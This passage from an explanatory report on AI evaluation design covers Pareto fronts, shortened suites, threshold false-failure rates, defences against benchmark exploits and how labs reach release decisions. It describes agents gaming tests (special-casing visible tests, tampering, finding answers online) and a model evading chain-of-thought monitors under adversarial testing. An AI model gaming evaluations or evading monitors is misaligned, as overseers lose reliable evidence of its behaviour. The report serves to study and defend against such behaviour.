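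The 50 tasks took about 15% of the running time and estimated each agent's full score to within 2.2 points on average. Their results correctly determined dominance for 33 of the 36 pairs of agents. But a single error about dominance can remove an agent from the front, and the resulting front omitted one of the three agents that belonged on it, though it included none wrongly.

Scores also vary between runs. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting scored 90.8% over five runs, give or take 1.8 points, and took about 90 seconds per task. On its highest setting, it scored 91.6% and took 127 seconds. The slower version is on the Pareto front because it leads by 0.8 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

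Shortening a suite to save money can make some of its scores less accurate. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 85 metrics from 15 benchmark configurations and found that metrics on the same benchmark often ranked models differently. It then tested five existing methods that pick a small set of test items to preserve one metric. When the sets contained a fifth of the items, their estimates of the other metrics were worse than those from a random sample of the same size in 70% to 98% of comparisons. A developer who shortened a suite by preserving its accuracy scores could therefore lose much of its information about safety. Choosing items to preserve all the metrics together reduced the average error by 35% compared with random sampling.

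*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) addresses the uncertainty in arenas, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Its method repeatedly compares each model with random opponents and records the model's average win rate on each objective. Once the evidence clearly shows whether a model is on the front, the method stops testing that model and uses the remaining comparisons for those still undecided.

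The method returns the correct front with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. In the worst case, and ignoring smaller factors, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{dK}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the number of models, $d$ is the number of objectives, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap that the method must resolve. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, and halving the gap quadruples it. Shan and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

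In tests on votes from three real arenas, the method found the correct front in all 100 trials on each. In one arena, only three of the 35 models were on the front across five objectives. About 22 would have been if the objectives had been independent. The objectives were evidently correlated, which kept the front small, but collecting more votes can't show whether the leading models were better at everything or had a style that voters liked on every objective.

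Shan and colleagues remove a model only if a rival beats it on every objective. D, the coding agent that special-cases the visible tests, ties with A on economy and safety, so it would no longer dominate A under this rule. A would return to the front, but D would also stay there.

### The cost of many thresholds

Minimum scores avoid some of these problems, but each one can wrongly reject a sound model. Suppose a suite has 20 independent tests, and each wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. The chance that a sound model fails at least one is

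$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

So about 64% of sound models would fail at least one test. If any failure blocks release, developers can't release most sound models. If they can release a model despite a failure, they will get used to explaining failures away, and a real failure will look much like the false ones.

The 64% figure is correct only if the tests err independently. If all 20 always erred together, only 5% of sound models would fail. The rate for a real suite is probably in between, and a developer could estimate it by running the suite several times on a model that people already trust.

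Making every test more lenient reduces false failures but lets more unsafe models through. For only 5% of sound models to fail at least one test, each test must wrongly fail just 0.26% of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an unsafe model that used to fail one of the tests half the time would fail it only 12% of the time with the more lenient pass mark.

Repeating failed tests works better than a lenient pass mark in this example. If a failure counts only when it happens twice, each test wrongly fails a sound model 0.25% of the time, and about 5% of sound models fail at least one of the 20. The unsafe model fails twice 25% of the time, double the rate under the lenient pass mark but half the original rate. Repetition doesn't help if the error comes from a faulty question or grader, because the same fault will produce the same result.

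### Design choices and the exploits they catch

No single design choice deals with every kind of exploit. In this table, agent C's tampering lowers its safety score, agent D special-cases the visible tests, and the last column is for an agent whose exploit raises every score.

| Design choice | C | D | Exploit that raises every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all scores | Readers can see the low safety score | Hidden | Hidden |
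| Minimum safety scores | Rejected | Passes | Passes |
| A few deciding scores, the rest diagnostic | Rejected if safety is a deciding score with a minimum | Exposed if a diagnostic score falls | Exposed if a diagnostic score is out of the exploit's reach |
| Measures withheld from tuning | May be exposed if the tampering fails on new tests | Accuracy drops back to A's level | Exposed unless it works on the withheld tests too |
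| Separate graders | Helps if the tampering relied on one grader | Little help | Helps if the exploit relied on one grader |
| Transcript review | Exposed if the transcript shows the tampering | Exposed if the reviewer reads the code | Exposed if the reviewer recognizes it |

Publishing all the scores lets outsiders apply their own weights and minimums. It also prevents selective reporting like that in the boxing game, provided the developer commits to a list of tests before running them. The main objection is that published tests become targets. Some of the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' study found the answers online. A developer can publish the scores and keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions were good.

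Minimum safety scores are the simplest defence against C. But besides causing false failures, they let a developer keep submitting new checkpoints until one passes. Reporting the number of attempts beside the result would make this visible.

Google's advice to use three to five metrics in a search suggests a compromise for larger suites, in which developers base release decisions on a few scores and use the rest as diagnostics. The deciding scores keep enough selection pressure to tell good models from weak ones, and the diagnostic scores stay more informative because nobody optimizes them. But developers can easily ignore a diagnostic score that can never stop a release, just as OpenAI overrode its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Letting the score stop a release would turn it into another threshold. As a middle course, developers can agree in advance which diagnostic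 results will trigger an investigation and who can end it.

Withholding some measures from tuning is the best of these defences against D. In *OWE-Bench*, one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden workloads. But a withheld test becomes part of the tuning if a developer sees a poor result, retrains the model and tests it again.

A low score on hidden tests doesn't prove cheating. In *OWE-Bench*, the average gap between visible and hidden test scores was about 11 points when the hidden cases resembled the visible ones and about 24 when they differed by design. Tests under new conditions reveal more weaknesses, but they make it harder to tell a model that gamed the visible tests from one that hasn't learned to generalize.

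Separate graders help when the grading process itself is the weak point, as on several of the benchmarks that BenchJack exploited. They help less when the fault is in how a suite combines its results. When Mao and colleagues repeated their analysis of the boxing game with a second judge model, 12 selections beat the full set instead of 11. The two judges' marks correlated at 0.945, and changing the judge couldn't fix a scoring formula that rewards leaving scenes out. Graders trained on similar data may also share blind spots.

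Transcript review is the only option in the table that examines how a model got its scores, so it can catch any of the three exploits. Wang and colleagues object that it works only after a model has cheated, adds a cost to every run, and relies on detectors that are easy to fool. They prefer to fix benchmarks beforehand, though their results show that some can't be fixed without a redesign.

It is also hard to know how many exploits a reviewer misses. Kapoor and colleagues checked their automated reviewer by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This shows how often its flags were correct, but estimating how many exploits it missed would require reading transcripts it had passed. Planting known exploits among the transcripts would give a rough estimate. If developers train models to avoid the reviewer's flags, the remaining exploits will be ones it can't detect.

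### How laboratories reach a release judgement

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 and clarified its alignment section six days later. According to the change log, the revised section identifies which evaluations OpenAI built after training. This is valuable because those evaluations can't have shaped the training. In the log, OpenAI also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognized tests, and the limits of monitoring.

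OpenAI's safety overview lists its findings one by one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. It describes alignment as the main way to prevent bad behaviour and monitoring as an extra safeguard.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports, from the same overview, that when tests pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model hides its reasoning in unrelated text. It concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend only on reading a model's reasoning.

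The number of flags is the number of misdeeds multiplied by the share that the monitor detects. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, Sol would receive 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40%. The evasion came from adversarial tests, so Astra may well have misbehaved less often. But the flag count can't establish that, and the evasion result is a reason to measure the detection rate separately for each model.

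Anthropic summarized its automated alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5 as a single overall level of misaligned behaviour, which it called low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A single figure makes models easy to compare, but it can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. Suppose a model shows each of ten unwanted behaviours in 2% of tests. If nine of them fall to 1.5% and deception rises to 5%, the average falls to 1.85% and the model appears to have improved.

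Anthropic doesn't rely on that figure alone. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, Anthropic also reports worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It says changes to the model's instructions in the claude.ai app largely dealt with these problems, and that it is working on them in training for future models. In effect, Anthropic judged the model together with its safeguards. That is reasonable for people who use the app, but those instructions don't protect people who use the model through other companies' products.

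Both companies also judge a new model partly by comparing it with earlier ones. This avoids having to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable, but standards can slip gradually. If five successive releases each score 2 points lower than the one before, a developer could call each one roughly comparable to its predecessor, despite a total drop of 10 points. Anthropic reduces this risk by comparing Mythos 5 with all its earlier models, and reports that it scored slightly worse than one of them, Mythos Preview. A fixed minimum on the most important measures would also stop the decline, as long as the tests stayed the same.
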